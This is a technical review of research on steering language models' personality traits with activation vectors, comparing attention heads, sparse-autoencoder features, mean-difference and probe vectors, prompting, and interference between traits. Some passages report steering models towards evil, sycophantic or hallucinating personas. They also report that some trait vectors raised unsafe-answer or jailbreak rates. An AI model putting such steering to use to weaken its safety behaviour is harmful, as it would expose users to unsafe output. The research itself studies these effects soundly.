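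In one study, researchers tested six personas, none of them a Big Five trait: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (defeatist). For each persona, they combined five pairs of opposite system prompts with 20 questions and computed the mean difference in activations over the answer tokens. The persona directions changed abruptly at one attention layer, layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama. Within that layer, they scored each head by the dot product between its contribution to the mean difference and the whole layer's mean difference. The same three heads stood out for almost every persona.

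They then told Qwen to adopt each persona and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero. Trait scores dropped sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Zeroing random heads had no such effect. This is evidence that the model relies on the high-scoring heads to play a persona.

To compare steering locations, Izawa and colleagues calculated the average trait score that each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or more out of 100. For humour in Qwen, steering the three heads reached 60.7, compared with 17.8 for the residual stream at the end of the layer and 29.6 for the residual stream just after attention. They tested raising and suppressing each persona, for a total of 12 comparisons per model. Steering the heads worked best in 11 comparisons for Qwen and 9 for Llama. Steering the residual stream just after attention worked best in the other three Llama comparisons,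 which made the model more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination.

An ordinary steering vector could produce the same result as steering the heads. Each head's output passes through a fixed matrix and is added to the residual stream. Adding a vector to three heads is therefore the same as adding a single vector to the residual stream just after attention. That vector is the sum of the three heads' contributions to the mean difference. The improvement comes from leaving out the contributions of the other heads and the earlier layers, which fits the idea that the full mean difference contains harmful components.

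The comparison may slightly favour the heads in Llama, because it used layer 14, which worked best for attention outputs, while the earlier residual-stream tests used layer 16. The number of such heads may grow with model size. In Gemma-3-12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, Izawa and colleagues found similar heads spread over several layers.

### Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder

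A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large learned set. Its training penalises using many features at once, which tends to make each feature correspond to a single recognisable concept. A researcher can therefore look for a feature that matches a trait and use it as a steering vector.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, steered the Big Five traits one at a time in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For each trait, a larger model wrote 500 pairs of sentences that described opposite reactions to the same situation. On a karaoke night, for example, the extravert picks upbeat songs and urges others to join in, while the introvert mostly watches. The researchers kept features that were active much more often in sentences showing one end of the trait than in sentences showing the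 other.

Most features that passed this filter were poor steering vectors. Three psychologists reviewed the effects of steering with 723 candidates and accepted 138, or 19%. One feature in layer 23 was active in 88% of the conscientious sentences and 10% of the careless ones, but steering with it hardly changed the model's answers.

Zhang and colleagues then chose one feature per trait and added its direction, scaled to five times the feature's largest recorded activation. They tested it on TRAIT, a multiple-choice personality test, where the score is the percentage of valid answers that choose a high-trait option. They also tested a mean-difference vector at the same layer with α = ±2. Where a cell has two figures, they are for downward and upward steering:

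| Trait | Unsteered score | Feature | Mean difference | Valid answers with mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 52 | 52 / 54 | 35 / 61 | 97% / 94% |
| Conscientiousness | 87 | 83 / 90 | 76 / 72 | 80% / 93% |
| Extraversion | 45 | 40 / 66 | 14 / 30 | 86% / 92% |
| Agreeableness | 71 | 63 / 78 | 42 / 81 | 99% / 99% |
| Neuroticism | 21 | 10 / 44 | 13 / 93 | 28% / 14% |

Steering with the features moved every trait in the intended direction, though openness barely changed. With these features, 94–99% of the answers were valid, about the same as without steering. Steering with the mean difference had much larger effects on openness and agreeableness, with few invalid answers, but it lowered extraversion and conscientiousness whichever way the researchers steered. With the neuroticism vector, the model repeated more than twenty times that it felt stuck in this situation, so the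 neuroticism score of 93 is based on only 14% of the answers.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that features are more stable than mean differences. Their results show this for only one steering strength for the mean differences, which they took from earlier work and used for every trait. That strength was clearly too high for neuroticism, and a lower one might have worked. They also applied the mean differences at the layers of the chosen features, which may not be the best layers for mean differences.

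Steering the features also changed social skills, as measured by the SocialEval benchmark. Raising extraversion increased the score for expressive skill from 45% to 52%, but reduced detail management from 50% to 41% and ethical competence from 46% to 36%. Zhang and colleagues see similar trade-offs in human personality research. Some categories are too small to support such comparisons. For example, the rise in organisational skill from 54.5% to 63.6% is consistent with one more correct answer out of 11.

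## Comparisons of extraction methods by their effect on behaviour

Steering studies differ in their models, texts and tests, so one can't tell from their scores which way of computing a trait direction works best. Blas and colleagues compared methods directly by computing six vectors for each Big Five trait at every layer of 14 models, then searching for the layer and strength at which each vector was most effective. A mean-difference vector worked best by a wide margin. But a second mean-difference vector, computed from different activations, did no better than the probes, so the choice of activations seems to matter more than the formula.

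### Six vectors from two sets of activations

Blas and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to write the training material, which consisted of short first-person statements that someone high in the trait would or would not identify with. They generated 35,000 statements of each kind and kept 500 that were grammatical and not near-duplicates.

The 14 models have 1 to 32 billion parameters and belong to the Llama, Gemma, Olmo and Qwen families. Each model processed the 1,000 statements in two ways. In the yes/no version, the researchers asked the model whether a statement such as "I like to see the best in others" described it, and filled in "Yes" or "No" as the answer. They took the activation from that answer. In the full-statement version, they prompted the model with "Tell me about yourself", filled in the statement as the reply, and averaged the activation over the whole reply.

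Blas and colleagues computed two mean-difference vectors, MDB from the yes/no answers and MDS from the full statements. They took the other four vectors from logistic probes on the yes/no answers, with an L1 or L2 penalty and with or without a constant term. They left out probe vectors from the full statements because those probes reached perfect test accuracy in only 0.6% of cases, while the yes/no probes always did.

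### The search for the best settings

For each vector, the researchers raised α one unit at a time, where a unit is the distance to a group's average activation. This makes the steps comparable between layers and models. They set no fixed upper limit and stopped if average fluency fell below 95% of its unsteered level, if more than 5% of answers fell below 90% of that level, or if the answers stayed the same for three steps in a row.

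The fluency score came from a classifier trained to recognise grammatical sentences, so it can fail to flag grammatical text that makes no sense. The researchers present a sample essay about *Finding Nemo* as an example of fluent steering, but in it a character is "rescued by a fish who is a diver".

At every step, the model answered a 120-item questionnaire and a set of situational tests. The situational answers began with "I would" and were at most 64 tokens long. Blas and colleagues scored these answers with their small trait classifiers, trained on the same statements used to produce the vectors.

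### Which vectors won

A vector won a comparison if it moved a trait further in the intended direction than any other vector, with ties counting as wins:

| Vector | Activations | Wins on situational tests | Wins on questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDS | Full statements | 89.5% | 47.3% |
| MDB | Yes/no answers | 1.2% | 28.6% |
| L2 probe, no constant | Yes/no answers | 2.1% | 27.7% |
| L2 probe, with constant | Yes/no answers | 2.0% | 27.0% |
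| L1 probe, no constant | Yes/no answers | 0.5% | 19.6% |
| L1 probe, with constant | Yes/no answers | 0.7% | 19.1% |

The shares of wins on the questionnaire add up to 169%, so the methods often tied and the questionnaire barely distinguished them. On the situational tests, MDS had the best result in almost every case.

The classifier may have exaggerated this lead, because it gives high scores to text that resembles the training statements, and MDS comes from activations recorded while a model produced those statements. Blas and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers are biased and used GPT-5.1 for their later comparison with prompting. GPT-5.1's scores also showed large effects from MDS, though they were 0.3 to 0.7 points below the classifier's on a scale where 6 means no effect and 10 is the maximum. The effect of MDS is therefore real, but its lead over the other vectors was not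 checked in this way.

### The effect of the activations

MDS and MDB use the same formula and the same statements and differ only in where the activations came from. MDB won 1.2% of the situational comparisons (about 7 of 560), while each L2 probe won about 2%. This suggests that the mean difference formula alone does not explain why MDS beat the probes.

Win rates say little about the order of the losers, because a vector that always comes a close second never wins. The actual scores are more informative. Blas and colleagues published them for conscientiousness in Qwen3-1.7B, which scored about 3.7 out of 5 without steering:

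| Vector | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDS | 1.4 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| MDB | 2.7 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| L2 probe, with constant | 2.7 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| L2 probe, no constant | 2.2 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| L1 probe, with constant | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| L1 probe, no constant | 3.4 | 3.9 | 0.5 |

Changing the activations raised the mean-difference vector's gap from 1.4 to 3.6. Replacing MDB with the L2 probe that has a constant term did not change the gap. These two vectors were probably nearly the same, since their best settings also almost matched: 60 and 59 units at layer 27 for raising the trait, and 2 units at layer 7 for lowering it.

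A likely reason the yes/no vectors are weak is that they mostly capture the difference between answering "Yes" and answering "No". Pushing a model towards "Yes" has no obvious effect on what it would do about an untidy office. The yes/no vectors may have done better on the questionnaire because it also asks the model to judge a statement and answer with one token. Agreement can't be the whole explanation, though. MDB raised the conscientiousness score to 4.8, and a model that agreed with everything would score that high only if almost none of the items were reverse-scored.

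To separate the two factors fully, one would also need probes trained on the full statements. The closest available comparison concerns emotions. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, computed probe and mean-difference vectors from the same activations and steered Llama-3.1-8B with both at the same length. They used Reddit comments with emotion labels and told the model to continue each comment in the same tone. The table gives the share of open-ended answers that a judge assigned to the intended emotion, and the share of multiple-choice self-reports that named it:

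| Tokens in the average | Vector | Open-ended answers | Self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | Probe | 73.2% | 98.6% |
| All tokens | Mean difference | 72.5% | 98.6% |
| Last token only | Probe | 58.0% | 51.4% |
| Last token only | Mean difference | 59.8% | 55.7% |

For open-ended answers, the choice of formula changed the result by less than 2 points, and the choice of tokens changed it by 13 to 15 points. The wording of the training text had a larger effect. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues removed the instruction to pretend to feel the emotion, the all-token probe's score fell from 73.2% to 45.5% on open-ended answers and from 98.6% to 5.7% on self-reports.

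### Regularisation as an explanation

Blas and colleagues give two reasons for the success of MDS. One is that full statements carry more meaning than "Yes" or "No", which fits the evidence above. The other is that regularisation can distort a probe's direction, while a mean difference gives the direction from one group's average to the other's.

The second reason doesn't hold for the L2 probes, because a stronger L2 penalty moves a probe towards the mean difference. It is more plausible for the L1 probes, whose penalty sets many weights to zero and which had the weakest results. But regularisation can't explain the large gap between MDS and MDB, since neither method uses a penalty.

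The formula used to extract a vector can still affect how well it steers. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments on truthfulness, the mean difference steered much better than the best probes. The personality study could not have detected such a difference if its L2 probes were nearly identical to MDB.

Sheta's results for the Big Five are consistent with this, since activation addition was more reliable than probe steering. *The Steerable Self* interprets this as a sign that the mean difference gives a direction useful for changing the model's behaviour as well as reading it.

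But Sheta writes that the interventions share a geometric direction. If so, the probe's failure must come from how it was applied, for example with a vector that was too short. Comparing the probe and the mean difference at equal length and fluency would show whether the probe's direction was also at fault.

### Is neuroticism harder to steer?

Sheta found neuroticism unusually hard to steer, but the results for MDS look different. Averaged over 13 of the 14 models, the lowest and highest situational scores that Blas and colleagues reached were:

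| Trait | Lowest | Highest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.9 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.6 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Extraversion | 1.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Agreeableness | 1.4 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Neuroticism | 1.2 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

Neuroticism was the hardest trait to raise to the top of the scale, but it reached the lowest scores, so its range was about as large as the others'. The three small Llama models in this study had neuroticism gaps of 3.1 to 3.4. The resistance Sheta observed is therefore not a general property of small Llama models, and may depend on the training texts, the judge or the strengths.

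Neuroticism is also hard to change with prompts. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that even strong personality prompts did little to change neuroticism and agreeableness in open-ended answers. They suspect this is because developers have trained chat models so thoroughly to be calm and agreeable.

### Strength and the number of steered tokens

Blas and colleagues tested how traits respond to steering strength, α. Using the best layer for each model, trait and direction, they tried ten evenly spaced values of α from zero to the best value. A straight line explained at least 95% of the variation in 48% of the 130 resulting curves, and at least 85% of the variation in 89% of them. They conclude that MDS gives nearly linear control over a trait.

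The linear fit is useful in practice, since half the strength should give roughly half the change, but it is weaker evidence about the shape of the relationship. The fitted range ends at the strength with the best score, so it leaves out any decline at higher strengths. A straight line can also fit an S-shaped curve well. For example, it explains 96% of the variance in ten evenly spaced points on a logistic curve that rises from 2% to 98%. The results are therefore compatible with the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, in which steering adds to the log-odds of a trait-consistent answer.

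The best steering strengths were 9 units for conscientiousness in Qwen3-1.7B and 8 units for raising openness in Gemma-3-12B. Adding the full difference between the low-trait and high-trait averages takes only 2 units, so these strengths move activations well past the average high-trait example. The proof that the mean difference best matches the two groups doesn't cover shifts this large.

Steering more tokens also had a larger effect. Adding MDS at every token of the answer worked best, followed by every second token. Even with the strength tuned separately for each schedule, stronger steering at fewer tokens did not make up for the tokens left out. This supports the suggestion that Frising and Balcells saw little change in long answers partly because they steered only one token.

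For the situational tests, the best layers were generally near the middle of the model. Questionnaire scores showed no clear pattern across layers, which is another reason to be careful about choosing settings from them alone.

### Vectors compared with prompts

Blas and colleagues compared MDS with Personality Prompting, which puts a short description of someone high or low in the trait into the system prompt. GPT-5.1 rated the situational answers from 1 to 5. The overall score for a method was

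Φ = average of (high score + 6 − low score)

where "high score" and "low score" are the ratings after steering a trait up and down, and the average is over the five traits. A method with no effect gets exactly 6, so subtracting 6 gives the average gap between upward and downward steering:

| Model | Gap with MDS | Gap with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.7 | 2.3 |
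| Gemma-3-27B | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.2 | 2.7 |

MDS did better in 11 of the 14 models. All three exceptions were Gemma models, including Gemma-3-1B, where MDS almost never worked. The reported gains in Φ, from 3.6% to 16.4%, understate the difference. The largest gain, in Olmo-3.1-32B, corresponds to a gap of 2.5 instead of 1.3.

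Using the prompt and the vector together worked better than using either alone in 13 of the 14 models. In Gemma-3-27B, the combination reached a gap of about 3.5, although the vector alone had a weak effect. Frising and Balcells found no added effect from combining the two, but they steered only one token in a forced choice. Here, the vector acted on every token of an open answer, and the prompt alone had not already produced the maximum effect.

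The comparison somewhat favours the vectors. The researchers chose the best layer and strength for each trait and direction using the same kind of situational test, but used fixed descriptions from earlier work as prompts. A similar search over prompts might have narrowed the gap.

Six months earlier, a study by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, which shares two authors with the later one, had found the opposite, that prompting was the strongest method overall across the Big Five. Extraversion was a partial exception, because a vector applied at a few well-chosen layers matched or beat the best prompt on situational answers and on a classifier's ratings of essays. The essay ratings are weak evidence, since the classifier chose between two labels and was right on only 61% of test essays. Prompts with several example statements had the drawback of making nearly every situational answer maximally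 extraverted.

Blas and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's uncalibrated units and too narrow a range of strengths. But for emotions, that study had searched very different ranges in different models, about 3 to 9 in a large Llama model and 1,000 to 1,800 in a Gemma model. Its personality vectors also came from yes/no answers. The later study tested vectors from yes/no answers with the new units and the unlimited search, and they still did much worse than MDS. For conscientiousness in Qwen3-1.7B, the gap with MDB was 1.4, not far above the 1.1 with the prompt. The change from yes/no answers to full statements may therefore explain much of the reversal.

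Blas and colleagues also did not test prompts with several example statements, which the best prompts in the earlier study often included.

Steering can also change behaviour not obviously related to the trait. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues used a vector to make Llama-3.1-8B more agreeable, it agreed with stereotypes more often. Training the model to be more neurotic made it easier to jailbreak. Some of the apparent damage in their tests may come from the scoring, because the automatic judges sometimes marked correct answers with a lot of emotional language as wrong.

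### Learned vectors and strengths that vary by token

Steering usually adds a mean-difference vector with the same strength at every token. *Steer Like the LLM* examines whether prompts also have a uniform effect across tokens. The method runs the model twice on an answer written under a persona prompt, once with the prompt and once without, and compares the activations at each token to find what the prompt added. The difference was large at some tokens, such as punctuation between sentences and points where the answer could have become less sycophantic, and close to zero at others.

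The proposed replacement learns how strongly to steer each token:

h ← h + α·λ(h)·z, where λ(h) = max(0, wᵀh + b)

The weights w determine how much steering the token needs based on its activation, and the vector z changes that activation. The model therefore uses separate directions for reading and steering, which avoids the assumption that one direction works well for both. Training adjusts w, b and z so that the steered activations match those under the prompt.

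The study also learned a constant vector with the same training objective, which separates the benefit of learning the vector from the benefit of varying its strength. The table gives average trait scores out of 100 for three personas (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating), with each method set to the same coherence as prompting:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
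| Mean difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Learned constant vector, one layer | 55.2 | 51.1 | 50.5 |
| Learned vector with varying strength, one layer | 71.2 | 76.5 | 61.5 |
| Learned constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Learned vectors with varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Learning the vector raised the score by 16 to 26 points, and varying its strength added another 11 to 25. With a looser coherence requirement of 80 out of 100, learning a constant vector still helped a great deal in the Llama models, but in Qwen the learned vector scored 73.5, slightly below the 74.8 of the mean difference. Varying the strength helped in all three models.

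When the vectors acted on all layers, varying the strength made little difference. Later layers can apparently redistribute a constant steering effect towards the tokens where it is useful. These vectors were trained together, so training could adjust each one to the others. Banayeeanzade and colleagues computed each layer's vector separately, and adding those vectors at all layers badly damaged the text at high strengths.

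In a broader test with 500 concepts for each of two Gemma models, *Steer Like the LLM* again found that the mean difference performed far worse than the other methods. In the larger model, it scored 0.32 out of 2, while prompting scored 1.08. Both learned single-layer versions scored 0.90, so varying the strength at a single layer added nothing. Varying the strength at all layers scored 1.12.

The study also combined steering with prompts to get models to follow instructions about answer format. Adding a learned vector with varying strength at one layer raised accuracy over the prompt alone in all four models, for example from 72.5% to 89.8% in Phi-3-mini. As with the Big Five, the two methods worked better together, although coherence fell slightly.

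The scores don't show that a learned vector would beat MDS for extraversion, because none of the three personas is a Big Five trait and the mean difference in this study came from a different dataset and layer search than MDS. Learning a vector also requires a prompt that already produces the trait, since the prompted model generates the training answers.

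## Why steering one trait moves the others

Most steering experiments score only the trait the researchers want to change. A vector meant to make a model more extraverted might also make it more open and less anxious, and researchers who measure only extraversion would miss this. Such side effects are likely because the trait vectors overlap.

### How much the five vectors overlap

Bhandari and colleagues steered the Big Five traits with mean-difference vectors averaged over layers. They report the cosine similarities between the five vectors but do not name the model.

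| | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.37 | −0.48 |
| Conscientiousness | | 0.04 | 0.33 | −0.41 |
| Extraversion | | | 0.25 | −0.46 |
| Agreeableness | | | | −0.55 |

If the trait vectors have length 1, adding the extraversion vector with strength α raises the reading along the openness vector by 0.68α and lowers the reading along the neuroticism vector by 0.46α. The reading along the conscientiousness vector hardly changes. Neuroticism has a negative cosine with every other trait, and all the other cosines are positive. Reversing the neuroticism vector to represent emotional stability would therefore make all ten cosines positive. This means the five vectors share a component that runs from undesirable to desirable traits.

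Bhandari and colleagues also ran PCA on the five vectors in each of four models, and the first three axes accounted for 93% to 96% of the variance. A high share is expected with only five vectors. PCA subtracts their average, which leaves at most four dimensions, so three axes would account for 75% even if the vectors were orthogonal and equally long. Without centring, they would account for 60%.

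The PCA result also adds little information beyond the cosines. Five unit vectors with the cosines in the table would give about 93%. Replacing neuroticism with emotional stability, which only reverses one vector, would lower this to about 90%, because the average that PCA subtracts would then contain more of what the vectors share.

When the researchers made all five vectors orthogonal, steering became much weaker, so they orthogonalized only the pairs whose cosine similarity exceeded 0.5. They published no figures for the comparison.

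### Removing the overlap

Three of the same researchers, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, later measured the side effects directly in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026). They steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B with the original vectors and with five modified sets. A GPT model rated the answers from 1 to 5 on every trait.

With Llama's original openness vector, the openness score was 3.1 points higher after upward steering than after downward steering. The neuroticism score was 3.5 points lower, so the side effect was larger than the intended effect. In the same comparison for Ministral, openness and agreeableness each changed by 3.3 points. Ministral's neuroticism vector changed neuroticism by only 0.7 points and extraversion by −1.2.

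The modified sets remove the overlap in different ways. Whitening adjusts all five vectors together, and the researchers used it with and without shrinkage, which is supposed to leave some overlap in place. The Gram–Schmidt procedure takes the vectors in order and subtracts from each one whatever it shares with those before it. The remaining two sets change only strongly overlapping pairs, by removing either all or half of the overlap. The table shows the results for Llama, averaged over the five vectors and ignoring signs:

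| Modification | Largest remaining cosine | Change in steered trait | Change in each other trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitening with shrinkage | 0 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Full whitening | 0 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Gram–Schmidt | 0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Overlaps above 0.5 removed | 0.47 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Overlaps above 0.5 halved | 0.53 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

Whitening made the vectors orthogonal, but the side effects were almost as large as in the sets that still overlapped. The fully whitened openness vector still lowered neuroticism by 3.0. Shrinkage apparently left no overlap either, so the two whitened sets were probably almost identical. Their individual scores differ by up to 0.25 points, which gives a rough estimate of the noise.

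Gram–Schmidt seems to have worked better than the researchers concluded. Two of its vectors pointed the wrong way in Llama, so steering towards conscientiousness lowered it by 3.0 points. The researchers blamed the order of the subtractions, but in their diagnostics, one vector retained exactly −1.00 of its original signal, meaning it was perfectly reversed. Standard software for this calculation can flip signs arbitrarily, so this is probably an easily corrected sign error. Apart from its sign, the conscientiousness vector was unusually specific. It changed openness, agreeableness and neuroticism by at most 0.2 points each, though it changed extraversion by 2.3. In Ministral, Gram–Schmidt had little advantage over whitening, with average side effects of 1.6 points compared with 1.7 for whitening.

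The method for measuring side effects may also be flawed. When openness was steered, all five published scores were multiples of 1/10. Nearly all the scores were multiples of 1/9 when conscientiousness or agreeableness was steered, and of 1/8 when extraversion or neuroticism was steered. These denominators match the number of items for each trait in the 44-item Big Five Inventory. So the steered model probably answered only the eight to ten questions about the steered trait, and the judge rated those same answers for all five traits.

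When an answer is about openness, the judge has little except its general tone to use in rating neuroticism. In a sample from the earlier paper, Llama steered towards low openness wrote that it was "not very good at trying new things" and felt more comfortable with the familiar. A judge could reasonably rate that as anxious. Part of the side effect may therefore come from how the traits look in text, and changing the vectors can't fix that part. A better test would steer openness and ask separate questions about neuroticism. Rating answers from a model that was prompted to be less open, instead of steered, would also show how much of the effect is due to the judge.

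The researchers also report that removing the overlap made the text less fluent. With upward steering, fluency fell from 4.9 to 3.8 for extraversion and from 5.0 to as low as 4.1 for openness. But the higher figures come from their earlier paper, where steering changed Llama's openness by only 1.2 points, compared with 3.1 in the new experiment. Fluency may have fallen because the steering was stronger. Fluency for openness was also about the same with full whitening as with the two sets that kept much of their overlap.

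The vectors may not have been orthogonal when the researchers added them. Their steering method projects each vector onto the main axes that the five share. Centred PCA gives at most four such axes, and five vectors can't all be at right angles to each other in four dimensions. If the projection came after the orthogonalisation, it brought back some of the overlap.

### Orthogonal vectors and independent traits

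Even perfectly orthogonal steering vectors may not move traits independently. In the earlier example with two numbers per activation, extraversion acts along (1, 0) and formality along (1, 2). These vectors have a cosine of 0.45, yet adding (1, 0) raises extraversion and leaves formality unchanged. Making the extraversion vector orthogonal to the formality vector gives (0.8, −0.4), a multiple of the earlier regression direction. Adding this new vector raises extraversion but also lowers formality, a side effect the original vector did not have.

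The side effect on another trait depends on how the later layers compute that trait. If they compute neuroticism as a weighted sum of activations with weights β, adding αv to the activations changes that sum by αβᵀv. Orthogonalisation makes v perpendicular to the researcher's neuroticism vector, but β may point in a different direction, so αβᵀv may not be zero. The angle between two vectors also depends on the choice of coordinates, as Yao, Li and Liu's argument about rescaling implies, even though that choice doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

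The earlier correction for correlated traits, which predicts activations from all the trait scores at once, suits this problem better because it lets the directions overlap. But it needs a score for every trait on every text, and each text used to build the Big Five vectors here was labeled high or low on only one trait.

The same distinction helps explain why the regression directions of Frising and Balcells overlapped so little. Suppose the mean differences for two traits are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), where the third number is something they share, such as a pleasant tone. Their cosine is 0.5. If the unrelated variation in the three numbers is uncorrelated and has variances of 1, 1 and 10, regression divides each number by its variance. This gives directions of (1, 0, 0.1) and (0, 1, 0.1), with a cosine of about 0.01. Regression nearly removes the shared part because tone is an unreliable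 sign of either trait, but both traits still come with a more pleasant tone in the model.

Alternatively, the regression directions may be nearly orthogonal because they are partly noise, since random directions in so many dimensions usually are. In either case, the angles between them do not show that the model can express one trait without the others.

### Retraining each probe after the previous one

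Producing a particular personality requires controlling several traits at once. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) added one logistic probe direction per trait, each at its own layer. They argue that this usually fails because the first vector changes the activations at later layers, where the other probes were trained only on unsteered examples.

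One solution is to train the probes in sequence. The second probe learns from a mixture of ordinary activations and activations that the first vector has shifted by random amounts. The third learns from activations shifted by the first two, and so on. Because the random shifts are unrelated to the new trait, the probe learns to ignore them.

For example, suppose the mean difference for the second trait is (1, 1) and the unrelated variation has variance 1 in both numbers. Fisher's discriminant also points along (1, 1). If random steering adds a variance of 9 to the first number, the discriminant's direction becomes (0.1, 1), which is almost orthogonal to the steering shift.

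Hoppe and colleagues tested a profile with high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness in Llama-3-8B. GPT-4 scored short answers to the 44 questionnaire statements. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds the text more predictable and usually rises as steering damages the text:

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
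| No steering | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Separately trained probes | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 27.2 |
| Sequentially trained probes | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 14.5 |

This profile is difficult because the extraversion and neuroticism vectors opposed each other in the cosines above, yet the method raised both traits. Scores on two general benchmarks did not change, but perplexity rose by 46%. The separately trained probes are a weak baseline, since probe directions often steer poorly even one at a time. A comparison with mean-difference vectors would show how much of the gain comes from the sequential training.

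Hoppe and colleagues also claim minimal interference between traits, but they give numerical scores only for the three traits they steered. The other two, openness and conscientiousness, appear only in radar charts. One sample answer suggests that steering affected openness. Given an openness item about having few artistic interests, the steered model gave an extraverted answer, calling itself "a total diva" who always has to be the star of the show. Sequential training also lowered the cosines between the probes, but that doesn't rule out interference, because the whitened vectors in Llama had cosines of zero and still had large side effects.

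### Adding and subtracting vectors

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim of independence. They computed a separate vector for each end of each trait, such as "outgoing" and "solitary", from the mean difference between Qwen2.5-7B's answers under opposite system prompts. To combine traits, they added the vectors without orthogonalising them.

Feng and colleagues call the vectors approximately orthogonal, although some overlaps are larger than those Bhandari and colleagues took as evidence of dependence. "Calm" and "dependable" have a cosine of 0.75, "outgoing" and "careless" 0.64, and "calm" and "careless" −0.71. Feng and colleagues attribute these overlaps to stereotypes in the training text and argue that the vectors still have largely separate effects.

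In their main test, they kept the outgoing vector at a strength of 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4 out of 100, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. Four neighbouring layers gave similar results. A second test used the nervous vector and measured carelessness, whose own vector has a cosine of 0.60 with it:

| Strength of nervous vector | Nervousness | Carelessness |
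|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

As steering strength increased from 0 to 2, carelessness rose 18% as much as nervousness, far less than the cosine might suggest. The careless vector at strength 2 raised the carelessness score to 96.2, so the smaller rise isn't because the model is hard to steer toward carelessness.

The side effects also seem to add together when vectors are combined. At a strength of 1, the inventive vector raised carelessness by 0.7 points and the nervous vector raised it by 7.7. Adding both vectors raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum. The exact match is probably partly luck, since the repeated runs in the main test had margins of about one point. If side effects are additive, a researcher could measure them and choose a combination of vectors that cancels them.

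These results conflict with the interference study. Adding the outgoing vector to Qwen at a strength of 1 barely changed agreeableness, from 90.8 to 91.0. In the interference study, steering extraversion in Ministral changed agreeableness by 3.3 points on a five-point scale. The models differ, and the Qwen comparison covers only upward steering from a score that was already high. The judge may also have found more evidence of agreeableness in questions written for that trait.

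Feng and colleagues measured untargeted traits only for selected pairs, so large side effects could exist among the pairs they did not test. "Calm" and "dependable" would have been a poor pair for testing increases, because their unsteered scores were already 96.1 and 93.5. The paper's main result, a score of 9.60 out of 10 compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning, comes from Llama-3-8B and measures only how well each vector changes its own trait.

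Steering a personality trait can also affect safety. On a set of harmful requests, the "inventive" vector raised Qwen's rate of unsafe answers from 25.3% to 29.8%, while the vector for the opposite trait, "consistent", lowered it to 20.5%.

### Computing a direction for the whole target

Another option is to compute a single vector for the desired combination. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* does this for eight functions from Carl Jung's theory: thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition, each in an introverted and an extraverted form. The theory has much weaker support than the Big Five, and the paper uses it only as a set of labels. Models answered a questionnaire as more than 2,100 fictional characters, which gave each character a score for every function.

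To get a joint direction for two functions, they added each character's two scores. They then took the mean difference in activations between the ten characters with the highest sums and the ten with the lowest. They checked whether the result was a combination of the two single-function directions by choosing weights to minimise the length of

r = u₁₂ − w₁u₁ − w₂u₂

Here u₁₂ is the joint direction, scaled to length 1, and u₁ and u₂ are the single-function directions. The remainder r has length 0 if the joint direction is an exact combination of the two, and length 1 if they explain none of it. The averages over twelve pairs were:

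| Model | Matching functions | Unrelated functions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.19 | 0.38 |

The researchers call the remainders substantial, but a remainder of 0.38 means the two single directions explain 86% of the joint direction's squared length (1 − 0.38²). Random vectors gave a remainder of 1.00, so the lower values for unrelated functions show that all these directions overlap considerably.

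Some of the remainder may also be noise. Each direction depends on only twenty characters, and the characters with the highest sums are partly different from those with the highest single scores. Two directions for the same function would probably not match perfectly if they were computed from different characters. Without measuring that mismatch, it isn't clear that a joint direction contains anything that simple addition misses.

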